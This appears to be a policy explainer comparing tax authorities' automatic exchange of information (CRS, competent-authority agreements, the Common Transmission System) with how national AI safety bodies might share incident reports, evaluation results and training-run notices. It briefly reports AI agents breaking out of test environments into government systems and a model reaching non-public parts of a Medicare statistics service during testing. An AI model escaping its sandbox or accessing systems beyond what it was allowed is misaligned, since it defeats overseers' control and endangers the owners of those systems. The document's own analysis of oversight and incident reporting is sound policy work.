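# Automatic exchange of information between national AI safety authorities

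## What is automatic exchange of information, and who would take part in it for AI?

Automatic exchange of information is an arrangement in which governments send each other agreed categories of data on a fixed schedule, or whenever a specified event occurs, without waiting for a request. Tax authorities run the largest example. Under the Common Reporting Standard (CRS), which the OECD developed with the G20 in 2014, banks tell their own tax authority each year about accounts held by foreign residents, and that authority passes the records to the account holders' home countries. According to the United Nations' *Guide to Increasing Tax Transparency* (2025), 111 jurisdictions had taken part by February 2025, and the records they sent in 2023 covered more than 134 million accounts with assets of almost €12 trillion.

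AI authorities have built nothing on that scale, but they face a similar problem to tax offices. Taxpayers can move money abroad, where their tax office has no powers. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, sell worldwide but are legally accountable to only a few governments. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes that American and Chinese firms outside the UK's jurisdiction develop most of the leading models. A British authority that wants to know what happened during the testing of one of those models depends on the company's goodwill or on another government.

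### Three ways to pass information

The Council of Europe and the OECD jointly drew up the main treaty in the tax field, the *Convention on Mutual Administrative Assistance in Tax Matters* (2011). It has a separate article for each of three modes of exchange.

Article 5 covers exchange on request, in which one government asks another about particular persons or transactions. The second government must find the answer if it does not already have it on file. The United Nations guide gives an example from South Africa. A trader told auditors that it had exported about 6,300 kilograms of gold jewellery to a customer abroad, and claimed back the 15% sales tax it had paid when buying the gold. The auditors suspected that the gold had never left the country. They asked the tax authority in the customer's country whether the customer was a real business, and learnt within 120 days that it was registered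 but had not traded in the period. South Africa collected 681.8 million rand (about €33 million) in tax and penalties.

Requests can produce detailed information. Kenyan auditors who doubted a loan between two related companies obtained the foreign lender's shareholder list, board resolutions, financial statements and tax returns, and then disallowed the interest as a deduction. But a government has to suspect something before it can make a useful request. The information must be "foreseeably relevant" to tax enforcement, and the other government may refuse a "fishing expedition", meaning a speculative request with no link to an open inquiry. Answers can also be slow and incomplete. When South Africa asked six countries to confirm a different exporter's shipments, the answers were partial and the last came nine months after the first request.

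In spontaneous exchange, under Article 7, the government that has the information acts first. For example, an auditor might find that a local firm has deducted commission fees paid to someone abroad. The auditor's office tells the other country, in case the recipient has not declared the income. The foreign authority investigates and finds that nobody received the fees, so the first country cancels the deduction. Such information tends to be useful because an official selected it, but this also limits the amount exchanged to what officials notice and bother to send.

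Article 6 provides in a single sentence that two or more parties agree on categories of cases and on procedures, and then exchange the information automatically. In a typical case, a French resident has a savings account in Singapore. The bank reports the balance and interest to Singapore's tax authority, which sends them to France, usually in September, along with similar records on other French residents. French officials can then check the figures against the resident's tax return, without anyone in either country having to suspect the resident of anything first.

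Tax authorities sent about 28,900 requests in 2023, compared with those 134 million account records. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because a request may bring back a whole case file and a CRS record may be only a few lines. Automatic exchange is meant to find cases that nobody knew to ask about, and officials can then send requests about the ones that interest them. The drawback is the volume of records, most of which describe people who have done nothing wrong.

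Automatic exchange also requires the sending authority to collect the information routinely, which the other two modes mostly do not. A tax office can answer a one-off request by asking a bank, but it can send 100,000 records every September only if a law obliges every bank to hand them over. For AI, who could take part would depend largely on which authorities have a comparable reporting law.

### Three kinds of AI information

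An incident report is a notice to an authority that an AI system has caused, or nearly caused, serious harm or a serious safety failure. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee mentions recent cases in which AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke out of test environments and got into government systems. A foreign authority that learnt of such a case could check whether its own hospitals, banks or ministries use the same model, and warn them. A yearly exchange like that under the CRS would be close to useless for these reports, so authorities would have to send them within a set number of days of receiving them.

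An evaluation result is the outcome of a test of a model's abilities or behavior, together with the test conditions. The test might measure whether a model can break into a computer network unaided. The conditions, which matter as much as the score, include the model's version, the tools it had, whether its safeguards were on, and the number of attempts. A foreign authority could use the result to decide whether the model needs further testing before people in its country rely on it, and could avoid repeating expensive work.

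A training-run notification is a notice that a developer is training, or will train, a model above a set size. Legislators usually measure size by the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The EU presumes that a model belongs in its most tightly supervised class if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Ten thousand chips working together, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second, would reach that threshold in about twelve days. FLOP are a crude proxy for what a model can do, but a developer can estimate them before training starts, unlike test results. With advance notice, a foreign authority could plan its own testing and question the developer while there was still time to act on the answers.

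### Who would send and receive

Countries exchange tax information only through competent authorities, the offices they designate for the purpose. The OECD's *Model Manual on Exchange of Information for Tax Purposes* (2021) describes how this works. Formally, the competent authority is often the finance minister or the head of the tax administration, who delegates the job to the manager of a small specialist unit. An auditor who wants information from abroad must go through that unit, which checks that a treaty covers the exchange and that the recipient will keep the information confidential. The convention lists the parties' competent authorities in an annex.

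Any AI equivalent would need a list of the same kind, and it is not obvious which bodies should be on it. People often use "AI safety regulators" to refer to two different kinds of body. An AI regulator is a public authority with legal power to require information from developers or to sanction them. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests and studies advanced AI, and most institutes have access to models only because companies allow it. *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 essay on the OECD's AI policy site, describes this difference in legal mandates as an obstacle to sharing data between countries.

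The table sets out the main bodies as of late 2026.

| Body | What it rests on | Can it demand information from developers? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission; Articles 91 to 93 of the EU AI Act | Yes, with fines behind the demand since 2 August 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology; no statute | No |
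| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Centre within NIST, the federal standards agency; a direction from the Commerce Secretary in June 2025 | No; it works through voluntary standards and agreements |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Set up in 2024 within a government-affiliated IT agency | No |
| Korea AI Safety Institute | Set up in 2024 within a state research institute; the AI Basic Act provides for it | No; the science ministry holds the Act's powers |
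| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Set up in 2024 at a university research centre, by government designation | No |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Set up in 2024 as a federal programme | No |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Grouping of research institutions, launched in 2025 | No |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | State regulator; rules of 2023 on public generative AI services, among others | Yes |

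The EU AI Office is the clearest example of a body that could play the role of a tax authority. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Office can now request information, request access to a model to evaluate it, require measures to reduce risk, fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It prefers to begin with technical compliance dialogues and keeps its formal powers for cases where these are not enough. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the Office's planned staff and budget too small for the work and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Act splits enforcement among several bodies, including the Office.

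CAISI, by contrast, has a mandate to write guidelines and best practices for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and to help industry develop voluntary standards, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). The British institute may have the strongest reputation for testing, but the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee states that it "is not a regulator". The MPs point out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release or hear about an incident.

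Britain's position may change. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office announced, in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), that ministers would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to get serious AI incidents and near misses identified and reported. An amendment followed a week later. Smith (2026), in the opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read it as letting the government inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. That is probably the broadest possible reading, and even on Smith's account the power would reach a developer as a critical supplier, for example because an energy company uses its model. The government has left the detail to later regulations and consultation. In mid-November the MPs still listed the lack of statutory access to models and of mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps in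 the British framework.

According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the British government wants to limit international information sharing under the bill to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. Japan, Korea and Singapore are not on that list, though their institutes belong to the same ten-member international network as Britain's. If the limit stands, Britain could collect AI incident reports by law but be unable to pass them to several of its closest partners in AI testing.

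### The laws that create the information

Four statutes matter most, because they oblige developers to tell an authority something.

The EU AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, regulates AI systems according to their risk. Its separate duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Under a 2026 amendment, the rules for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

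California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in force from 1 January 2026, covers transparency and incident reporting by frontier developers. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar, and its duties begin on 1 January 2027. Korea's AI Basic Act, passed in December 2024 and in force from 22 January 2026, is a framework law that combines support for the AI industry with duties on high-impact systems and very large models.

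The two American laws create a difficulty that the tax system does not have. Developers in California send their incident reports to a state emergency-services office, but CAISI, the federal body that represents the United States in the international network, has no claim to those reports. Before a foreign government could receive them, the federal government and California would have to agree on who the competent authority is.

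A country that joins the CRS needs a law that makes its banks report, an agreement with each partner on what to send and when, and systems that can move the data safely. The EU has a reporting law for AI, California and Korea have versions of one, and Britain is still deciding whether to adopt one. It is therefore more useful to ask which parts of the tax system would work for incident reports, evaluation results and training-run notifications, and which work only for bank accounts, than to ask whether AI authorities should copy all of it.

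## What do governments already tell each other about AI?

Governments share information about AI through a few channels, most of them new. The main ones are a network of AI safety institutes, a partnership between Britain and Canada, an incident channel between the United States and China, a pilot scheme that Singapore has proposed, and a declaration that nine governments signed in Paris in November 2026.

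An exchange of information between two governments is automatic only if it follows an agreed rule, and is otherwise spontaneous, because an official has to decide to send the information, however friendly the governments are.

### The network of institutes

The largest channel is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose members first met in San Francisco in November 2024. They are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. In their founding mission statement, they planned to develop common practices for testing advanced AI and said that this might include sharing results from domestic evaluations "as appropriate". That wording lets each member decide whether to share a result, and the members set no deadline or format for sharing.

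After talks in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the new name as a renewed focus on the science of testing. On paper, this narrowed the remit. The members' public accounts of their work since then cover how to measure what models can do, but not incident reports or training-run notifications. The change may be smaller than it looks, because testing was already a large part of the network's work and the British and American institutes had both dropped "safety" from their names earlier in 2025.

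Members of the network have mostly shared methods. They have run joint tests, and Britain is leading work on a best-practice document. In *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which the UK AISI published on the network's behalf, members agree that evaluators should state what a test is for, describe each test separately, estimate the uncertainty, and explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. This helps prepare for exchange, because a foreign authority can do little with a score without knowing how the tester got it.

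A year after members promised to share results "as appropriate", they and AI companies had not agreed on what information evaluators should share or withhold. The difficulty is that a tester who explains exactly how to get dangerous help from a model may teach other people to do it.

### Britain and Canada

Britain and Canada announced a partnership on AI safety science in May 2024 and renewed it on 13 October 2026. Under the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two governments will establish "regular exchanges" on frontier AI capabilities, emerging risks, evaluation methods and best practice. They will explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, and work on security standards that both countries can recognise.

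"Regular exchanges" is the closest any of these governments has come to publishing a schedule, and it is far less specific than the tax model. The governments have not announced how often the exchanges will happen or what each side must contribute, and an annual seminar would probably satisfy the wording.

They also plan to improve their information-sharing arrangements, using "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". In effect, staff at the two institutes can discuss methods fairly openly, while anything sensitive goes through the intelligence alliance. This is practical because the alliance already has secure systems and long-standing rules for handling secrets, which a young institute would need years to build. The drawback is that most members of the institutes' network are outside the alliance.

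A second limit is that the institutes have no power over developers. Even if the institutes had to share everything they knew, they could share only what companies had chosen to show them and what they had found in their own tests.

An exchange between the British institute and the EU AI Office would be different, because the Office can demand information. *Looking Ahead* (2025), an Oxford policy brief by Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, sorts the two bodies' common activities into four levels of engagement, from joint work to deliberate separation. It suggests that they could recognise each other's evaluation results, but that each would work alone on tests that need sensitive information or special access to a model. It also suggests that each body share incidents when it receives reports of them at home, but that the two handle the most sensitive cases separately, such as cybersecurity incidents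 at AI companies.

That suggestion on incidents would amount to automatic exchange if the two bodies adopted it as a rule, because each domestic report would trigger sharing with the other body. So far it is only a proposal. The exchange would also be lopsided today, since the EU legally requires developers to report incidents and Britain does not. Thurnherr and colleagues raise another difficulty, which is that the British institute handles companies' proprietary information and the AI Office is a regulator. A developer that voluntarily lets British testers examine its model might become less willing if their findings went to an office that could fine it.

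### The American-Chinese incident channel

Before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, US and Chinese economic officials met in New York and discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. At the end of the visit, the two governments announced a communication mechanism for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI, with a session due in November (Associated Press, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, ABC News, 2026).

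China and the United States describe the arrangement differently. China's foreign ministry calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and says that it covers the technology's risks and benefits. The White House calls it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The new term could mean that the channel covers only the most advanced models, which would exclude a failure in an ordinary hospital or banking system. It could equally be just a change of vocabulary. The US National Security Agency (NSA) now uses "frontier SI companies" for the firms that most people call frontier AI developers.

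Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has given the fullest account of the channel's purpose. He described a direct way for either government to quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its models. In November he added that the dialogue would include sharing testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected it to cover pre-release checks on advanced systems and human authority over consequential decisions. China's public summary did not list these subjects.

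EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that neither government has said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify, or what the receiving side should do after an alert. The channel needs these details to work. In tax terms, the two countries have agreed to exchange information before naming their competent authorities or defining a category of information to exchange.

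Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, compared the plan with the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow in the Cold War. He warned that without shared criteria a government could mistake a technical event for an attack. OpenAI, for instance, disclosed that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models got into non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service. The company reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the service had belonged to a Chinese ministry, American officials would have had to decide whether the event was serious, how soon to admit it and whom to call, while Chinese officials decided whether to believe it was an accident.

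Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, suggested that cooperation might begin with small exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive. He thought distrust could slow even these exchanges.

It is unclear whether the November session took place. By 17 November the two governments had not announced a separate date for it. Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen around the Asia-Pacific summit, where AI was on the agenda. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That agreement does not settle who reports which incidents. The mood for a broader agreement was poor, judging by Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). In mid-November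 Bessent was still describing the alert channel as something the two countries were setting up, so it had probably carried no alerts by then.

### Singapore's pilot and the Paris declaration

On 21 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly, a group of leaders launched a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which urged governments to share reports of serious safety incidents, among other things. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, signed it, and Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, endorsed it. Two attempts to make the idea more definite followed within seven weeks.

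Wong made the first proposal at a virtual leaders' meeting that Finland and Norway hosted on 28 October. According to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026), he proposed that interested countries test a way of sharing reports of serious AI failures and near misses. They would first agree on categories of incident and the details to record, then look for secure ways to collect and exchange the reports. After a trial, they would decide whether a wider arrangement was workable. Participation would be voluntary, and the exchange would respect security and commercial sensitivities.

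The laws in Europe and California require developers to report, whereas Wong wants reports from the governments, businesses and other organisations that use AI, because they may run into failures that developers never see or never have to report. He compared this to aviation, where reviewing near misses has helped improve safety standards. The design suits a country like Singapore, which has many users of advanced AI but is not home to the companies that make the leading models, because it would let the country contribute reports as well as receive them.

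The weakness of a voluntary scheme is that a hospital or bank has little reason to report a failure that embarrasses it. Finland and Norway announced that experts from interested countries would continue the discussion, but they gave no timetable and did not say that anyone had accepted the pilot.

The second attempt was the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the UK signed it in Paris on 9 November, as did the chief executives of nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Three EU member states signed but the EU did not, so the AI Office has made no promise under it.

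The wording is firmer on evaluation results than on incidents. The signatories "agree to publish the non-sensitive findings" of evaluations in a standardised format and to create a public repository for them, which could also hold testing protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and stress test results. Publication is in some ways simpler than exchange, because a government does not need an agreement with each partner or a secure line, and countries that did not sign can read the results too. But the signatories did not define "non-sensitive", and the results that a foreign authority would most want, such as how well a model can attack a power grid, are the least likely to qualify.

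On incidents, the leaders wrote that they "recognize the value" of agreeing on a common classification and of sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents and losses of control over AI, including early signs of serious harm. Companies and governments could share this information with each other or among themselves. The leaders also recognised the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be". No signatory has to send another government anything, which is a surprisingly modest commitment given that the leaders had written earlier in the same text of the urgency of "tangible and immediate results" in incident reporting.

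Developers do promise to disclose the capabilities, limitations and known risks of their models. The text leaves open to whom, and by when.

### How Britain heard about the weak cryptography

A case from early December 2026 illustrates how urgent information about AI travels between governments. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the companies' joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), both promptly told the US government and then consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

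On 2 December the NSA, the main civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, and the White House's cyber director made the news public. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA still urged the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods that should also withstand quantum computers.

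The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), confirmed to journalists that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms now in use. The NCSC had learnt of it from its American partner through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026).

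This was a spontaneous exchange. The NCSC could hardly have asked for a discovery it did not know about, and nobody has pointed to an agreement that obliged the Americans to share it. Two companies told the US government, and an American security agency then told the NCSC. Whitehouse did not name that agency, but he referred questions about the discovery to the NSA, so the NSA is the most likely source. The AI institutes do not appear in these accounts, although the discovery came out of tests on AI models. CAISI may have played some part inside the US government.

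The briefing seems to have been useful to Britain. Whitehouse could tell the public with some confidence that there was no immediate threat, and he also insisted that Britain's existing deadlines for replacing old encryption "aren't optional". The NCSC did not change those deadlines, which require the highest-priority systems to move to new encryption by the end of 2030.

A spontaneous exchange also has clear limits, because the sender decides what to share, when, and with whom. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms, and said the NSA should answer questions about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret. The date the Americans told Britain is not public, so outsiders cannot judge whether the warning took days or months. It is also not public whether they told Japan, Korea or the EU, whose banks and ministries depend on the same encryption.

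Anthropic, OpenAI and the British government had all signed the Paris declaration by the time the news came out, though the companies may have made their reports before signing. The companies' joint statement mentions telling only the US government, and Britain heard through the US government.

### Is any of this automatic?

No. Each channel leaves governments to decide case by case what to send, or has yet to carry anything.

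| Channel | Who takes part | What it covers | Is sharing a duty? | State in early December 2026 | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International network | Nine countries and the EU | Testing methods; evaluation results "as appropriate" | No | Running | Spontaneous |
| UK-Canada partnership | Both governments and their institutes | Capabilities, risks and methods; sensitive reports through Five Eyes | No, though the exchanges are to be "regular" | Renewed in October | Spontaneous |
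| US-China channel | The two governments | Serious incidents; testing methods | A promise between leaders, with no published terms | Agreed; probably unused | Spontaneous as described so far |
| Singapore's pilot | Any interested country | Failures and near misses that users of AI report | No | Proposed | Spontaneous, if it starts |
| Paris declaration | Nine governments and nine companies | Incident information; evaluation findings for publication | A pledge to publish, none to send | Signed | Publication for evaluations; spontaneous for incidents |
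| Cryptography briefing | US security agencies and the NCSC | One discovery from tests of unreleased models | None known | Completed | Spontaneous |

None of the channels has a published procedure for exchange on request either. An official at one institute can email a colleague at another, but the colleague has no obligation to answer or to find the information. Tax authorities have this obligation under their convention, which makes their requests worth sending.

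The table covers exchange between separate jurisdictions. Within the EU, the AI Act sets rules for sharing information between national authorities and the Commission. Sharing is easier to arrange there because they all apply the same law.

Some channels are closer to automatic exchange than others. The US-China channel may need the fewest changes, since an agreed definition of a serious incident, a deadline for reporting one and a named office on each side would be enough. Even one alert a year would qualify as automatic exchange if the event itself triggered the alert. But the US and China also have the most reason to argue over the wording of the definition. Singapore's pilot would begin with the categories, which is the right place to start, but it has no members yet. The institutes' network has members and a working routine, but it would need a new mandate to carry anything beyond methods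 and the occasional result.

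## How do tax authorities exchange information automatically?

Every September, Singapore's tax authority sends Denmark's tax authority a file on the bank accounts that Danish residents hold in Singapore. No official in either office chooses which accounts to include, whereas the AI channels described so far all depend on an official deciding to send something. The exchange relies on a treaty, a law in each country that makes banks collect the data, a common standard for what they collect, an agreement between the tax authorities, and a shared file format and transmission system.

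### The treaty

The legal basis is Article 6 of the tax convention, which leaves the categories of data and the procedures for governments to agree among themselves. A government that ratifies the convention owes bank data to others only after its tax authority has signed a further agreement.

The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Mutual Administrative Assistance in Tax Matters* (2011) says automatic exchange typically involves bulk information, meaning many cases of the same type that the sending country already collects periodically. The report adds that automatic exchange might not be worthwhile if one country had little bulk information to send or if the two economies had few links. It also says partners need not send each other the same items equally often.

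The convention, which permits automatic exchange, opened for signature in 1988, but the OECD did not adopt a common system for it, the CRS, until February 2014, according to the *Consolidated Text of the Common Reporting Standard* (2025). The first exchanges followed in September 2017. The delay was partly due to limited membership, since only countries in the Council of Europe or the OECD could join the convention before a revision in 2010. Now 152 jurisdictions take part, and the convention is in force in 144 of them, according to the tax news service RegFollower (2026).

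The same treaty supports several kinds of exchange. The OECD's *Tax Transparency Resource Centre* lists six multilateral agreements, which cover bank accounts, crypto-assets, income earned through digital platforms, large companies' country-by-country reports, the global minimum tax, and schemes for avoiding the CRS. To exchange a new category of data, governments sign another agreement without changing the treaty. AI authorities could work the same way, starting with incident reports and adding evaluation results later. They could not use this treaty, though, because it is a Council of Europe convention whose Article 4 limits exchange to information relevant to tax laws.

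### What banks have to report

The CRS binds banks only after a country enacts it. Some countries copied the text. The Central Bank of the UAE's *Section IV Due Diligence for New Individual Accounts* (2017) reproduces the standard's rules on new customers. The Attorney General's Chambers' *Revised Laws of Saint Lucia (2023)* include the standard as a schedule to a statute, with a local "Registration Number" where the OECD's text has a tax identification number. Copying helps because it gives banks in different countries almost the same duties.

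Singapore put its version of the Common Reporting Standard into its Income Tax Act and regulations dating from 2016. Banks must register with the Inland Revenue Authority of Singapore (IRAS) by 31 March and file a return for the previous year by 31 May, according to IRAS's *Common Reporting Standard (CRS)*. Since an increase in November 2021, a bank that does not file has risked a fine of S$5,000 on conviction, plus S$100 for each further day. That is little for a bank, but more than 90% of institutions were already filing on time when IRAS announced the increase.

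Banks must find out where each customer is resident for tax and report the accounts of those resident in a partner country. A new customer states their tax residence in a form called a self-certification. The bank checks whether the statement is plausible against the other documents it collected when the account was opened, including those for money-laundering checks.

The British tax authority, HMRC, tells banks to record the tax residence of every customer, even if Britain exchanges no data with the country concerned. Under the guidance in HMRC's *Due Diligence*, they must keep these records for five years, so when another country joins the system, British banks already know which of their customers live there.

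Account holders could try to avoid being reported by putting their money in a company's name. So if a company mainly holds investments, the bank must identify the people who control it and report the account for them as well. The accuracy of the data depends partly on how reliably banks do this.

For each reportable account, the bank supplies:

- the holder's name, address and tax identification number, and an individual's date and place of birth;
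- the account number, and the bank's own name and identifying number;
- the balance at the end of the year, or the fact that the account was closed;
- the year's income, which means interest for a deposit account, and interest, dividends, other income and sale proceeds for an account that holds shares or bonds.

The tax authority then sends abroad the same information the banks had to report, according to the OECD's commentary on the standard.

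### Each record goes to the country of residence

Perhaps the most important rule in the system is that a record goes to the country where the account holder is resident for tax, regardless of the holder's nationality or the account's currency. If a Danish citizen lives in Spain and banks in Singapore, the record goes to Spain.

As a result, each country receives data only on its own taxpayers. Spanish officials can compare the record with the person's tax return, or find that none was filed, and Danish officials never see the record. The sending authority does not need to know Spanish tax law or guess what Spain would find useful, because the bank has already written on a form where the record should go.

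One account can produce records for more than one country. If a person is resident for tax in two countries, both receive the record. If a company resident in one country has owners in another, the account can produce records for each country. No one has to exercise discretion in these cases, since the country of residence still determines where each record goes.

The rule also makes the exchange easier to accept politically. A citizen might reasonably object to 100 governments knowing their savings balance, but has less reason to object to their home tax office learning a figure they should have declared to it anyway.

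### The agreement between tax authorities

The OECD's *Multilateral Competent Authority Agreement on Automatic Exchange of Financial Account Information* sets out the terms of the exchange. Using one text saves a great deal of negotiation, because 100 countries would need 4,950 separate agreements to link every pair. The exchanges themselves are still bilateral, and signing does not by itself oblige an authority to send anything.

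To take part, an authority must give the OECD's secretariat six notifications:

1. Its country has the laws needed to apply the CRS, and from which dates.
2. Whether its country will send data without receiving any.
3. Which methods of transmission and encryption it will use.
4. Which safeguards for personal data, if any, it requires.
5. It has adequate measures to keep data confidential, with a completed questionnaire attached.
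6. Which countries it intends to exchange with.

The agreement takes effect between two authorities only when the convention is in force for both, both have filed their notifications, and each has listed the other. If Denmark lists Panama but Panama does not list Denmark, neither sends the other anything under the agreement. Each government can therefore block exchange with any partner.

Governments face pressure not to use that veto freely. The Global Forum, a body of over 170 members that monitors and peer-reviews tax information exchange, asks governments to exchange with every "interested appropriate partner". The OECD's *Peer Review of the Automatic Exchange of Financial Account Information 2025 Update* (2025) defines these as jurisdictions that want the information and meet the expected confidentiality standards. A country can legally leave such a partner off its list, but it must answer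 to the other members for doing so.

Tax authorities must send each year's data within nine months of the end of that year, so the records for 2025 were due by 30 September 2026. This duty applies only if both countries had the necessary reporting laws in effect for the year the data covers.

An authority must tell its partner if it has reason to believe that an error has led to wrong or incomplete reporting, or that a bank is breaking the rules. The partner must then take the measures its own law allows. Denmark cannot inspect or fine a bank in Singapore, but it can make Singapore's authority responsible for dealing with the problem. Under Article 10 of the convention, a government that receives information that conflicts with its own records must also tell the sender.

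An authority can immediately suspend exchange with a partner, by written notice, if it determines that the partner has seriously failed to comply. Serious failures include breaking the confidentiality rules, sending late or inadequate data, and exempting so many banks or accounts that the exchange loses its purpose. The authority makes this finding itself, without a court or panel. Either side can ask for consultations about a difficulty, but an authority can suspend exchange without consulting first.

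An authority can leave the whole agreement or end the exchange with a single partner. Either way, it must give twelve months' notice, and the change takes effect on the first day of the month after the notice period ends. Notice given on 10 March 2026, for example, would take effect on 1 April 2027. The data the authority has already received stays subject to the convention's confidentiality rules.

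Under these terms, a government can withdraw for political reasons only slowly, but its partners can quickly stop sending it information if it leaks any. That balance seems sensible for AI information too, especially since a leaked test result may be much more dangerous than a leaked bank balance.

The agreement's signatories share the secretariat's administrative costs equally, though some countries qualify for an exemption. Amendments need the consent of every authority that has the agreement in effect.

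Crypto-assets have a separate agreement, the OECD's *Multilateral Competent Authority Agreement on Automatic Exchange of Information*, which follows the same structure. It keeps the mutual listing, the nine-month deadline, the duty to report errors and immediate suspension. There are a few differences:

- It requires a seventh notification, in which an authority can ask its partners' consent to use the data for taxes that its country excluded when it joined the convention.
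- It names the OECD's Common Transmission System as the default way to send data. The account-data agreement leaves the method for authorities to agree.
- Twelve months' notice is the default for leaving, but the departing authority can specify a different period.
- It has no clause on sharing costs, and it does not list excessive exemptions among the examples of serious non-compliance.

Countries that prefer not to use a multilateral agreement can make a bilateral agreement under an existing tax treaty, or rely on regional legislation that covers both reporting and exchange. The OECD sets out these options in its commentary on the crypto agreement.

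### The file format and the transmission system

The account-data agreement requires authorities to use a common file format written in Extensible Markup Language (XML), which stores text with a label on each item. Every sender puts the interest figure under the same label, so a computer in Copenhagen can find it in a file from Singapore.

The convention's drafters listed the benefits of standard forms long before the CRS existed. Number codes remove the need for translation, the work goes faster, and the receiving authority can load the data into its own system and match it against tax returns. They added that these benefits depend on many countries using the same forms.

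The files travel through the Common Transmission System, which the OECD developed in 2016 and 2017 and the Global Forum now manages. According to the OECD's *Common Transmission System Request for Information* (2023), the sending authority signs the file with its private key, a secret code that proves who sent it. It compresses the file and encrypts it with the recipient's public key, so that only the recipient can read it. It then adds routing details and uploads the package. The recipient downloads the package, decrypts it and checks the signature.

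The system's operator can see the routing details but not the tax data, and the system keeps a package only until the recipient collects it. It also blocks any type of data that the two countries have not agreed to exchange. A central database would be a much more attractive target for hackers, because one break-in could expose everyone's records.

In 2023, 110 tax authorities used the system, making around 150,000 transmissions a year. It first carried bank account and corporate tax information, and a version that went live in February 2021 can carry 25 types of tax information, including answers to individual requests. In 2023 the OECD asked potential suppliers whether they could provide post-quantum encryption for the next version. That question looks more pressing since the cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026.

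The OECD supplies only the connection. Each country needs its own system to collect banks' returns, prepare files to send and read the files it receives. This takes enough work that 88 officials from 33 jurisdictions attended a training event on it, which the OECD describes in *Global Forum Secretariat hosts event on developing a solution for automatic exchange*.

### An example: a Danish resident's account in Singapore

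Suppose an engineer who lives in Aarhus takes on work in Singapore and opens a deposit account there on 10 March 2025. The person and the sums are invented, but the procedure is in force.

On 10 March 2025, the engineer certifies that she is resident in Denmark for tax and gives her Danish tax identification number. The bank checks this against her passport and proof of address and finds no conflict. If she had claimed to be tax resident only in Singapore but given an address in Aarhus, the bank would have had to question the claim.

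**31 December 2025.** The account holds S$240,000 and has earned S$6,000 in interest during the year.

**2 February 2026.** IRAS publishes the list of countries whose residents the banks must report for 2025. Denmark is on it.

By **31 May 2026**, the bank files its return with IRAS. The return includes the engineer's record along with those of all its other reportable customers.

In September 2026, Singapore's tax authority, IRAS, combines the records on Danish residents from all of Singapore's banks, encrypts them for Denmark and sends them through the Common Transmission System.

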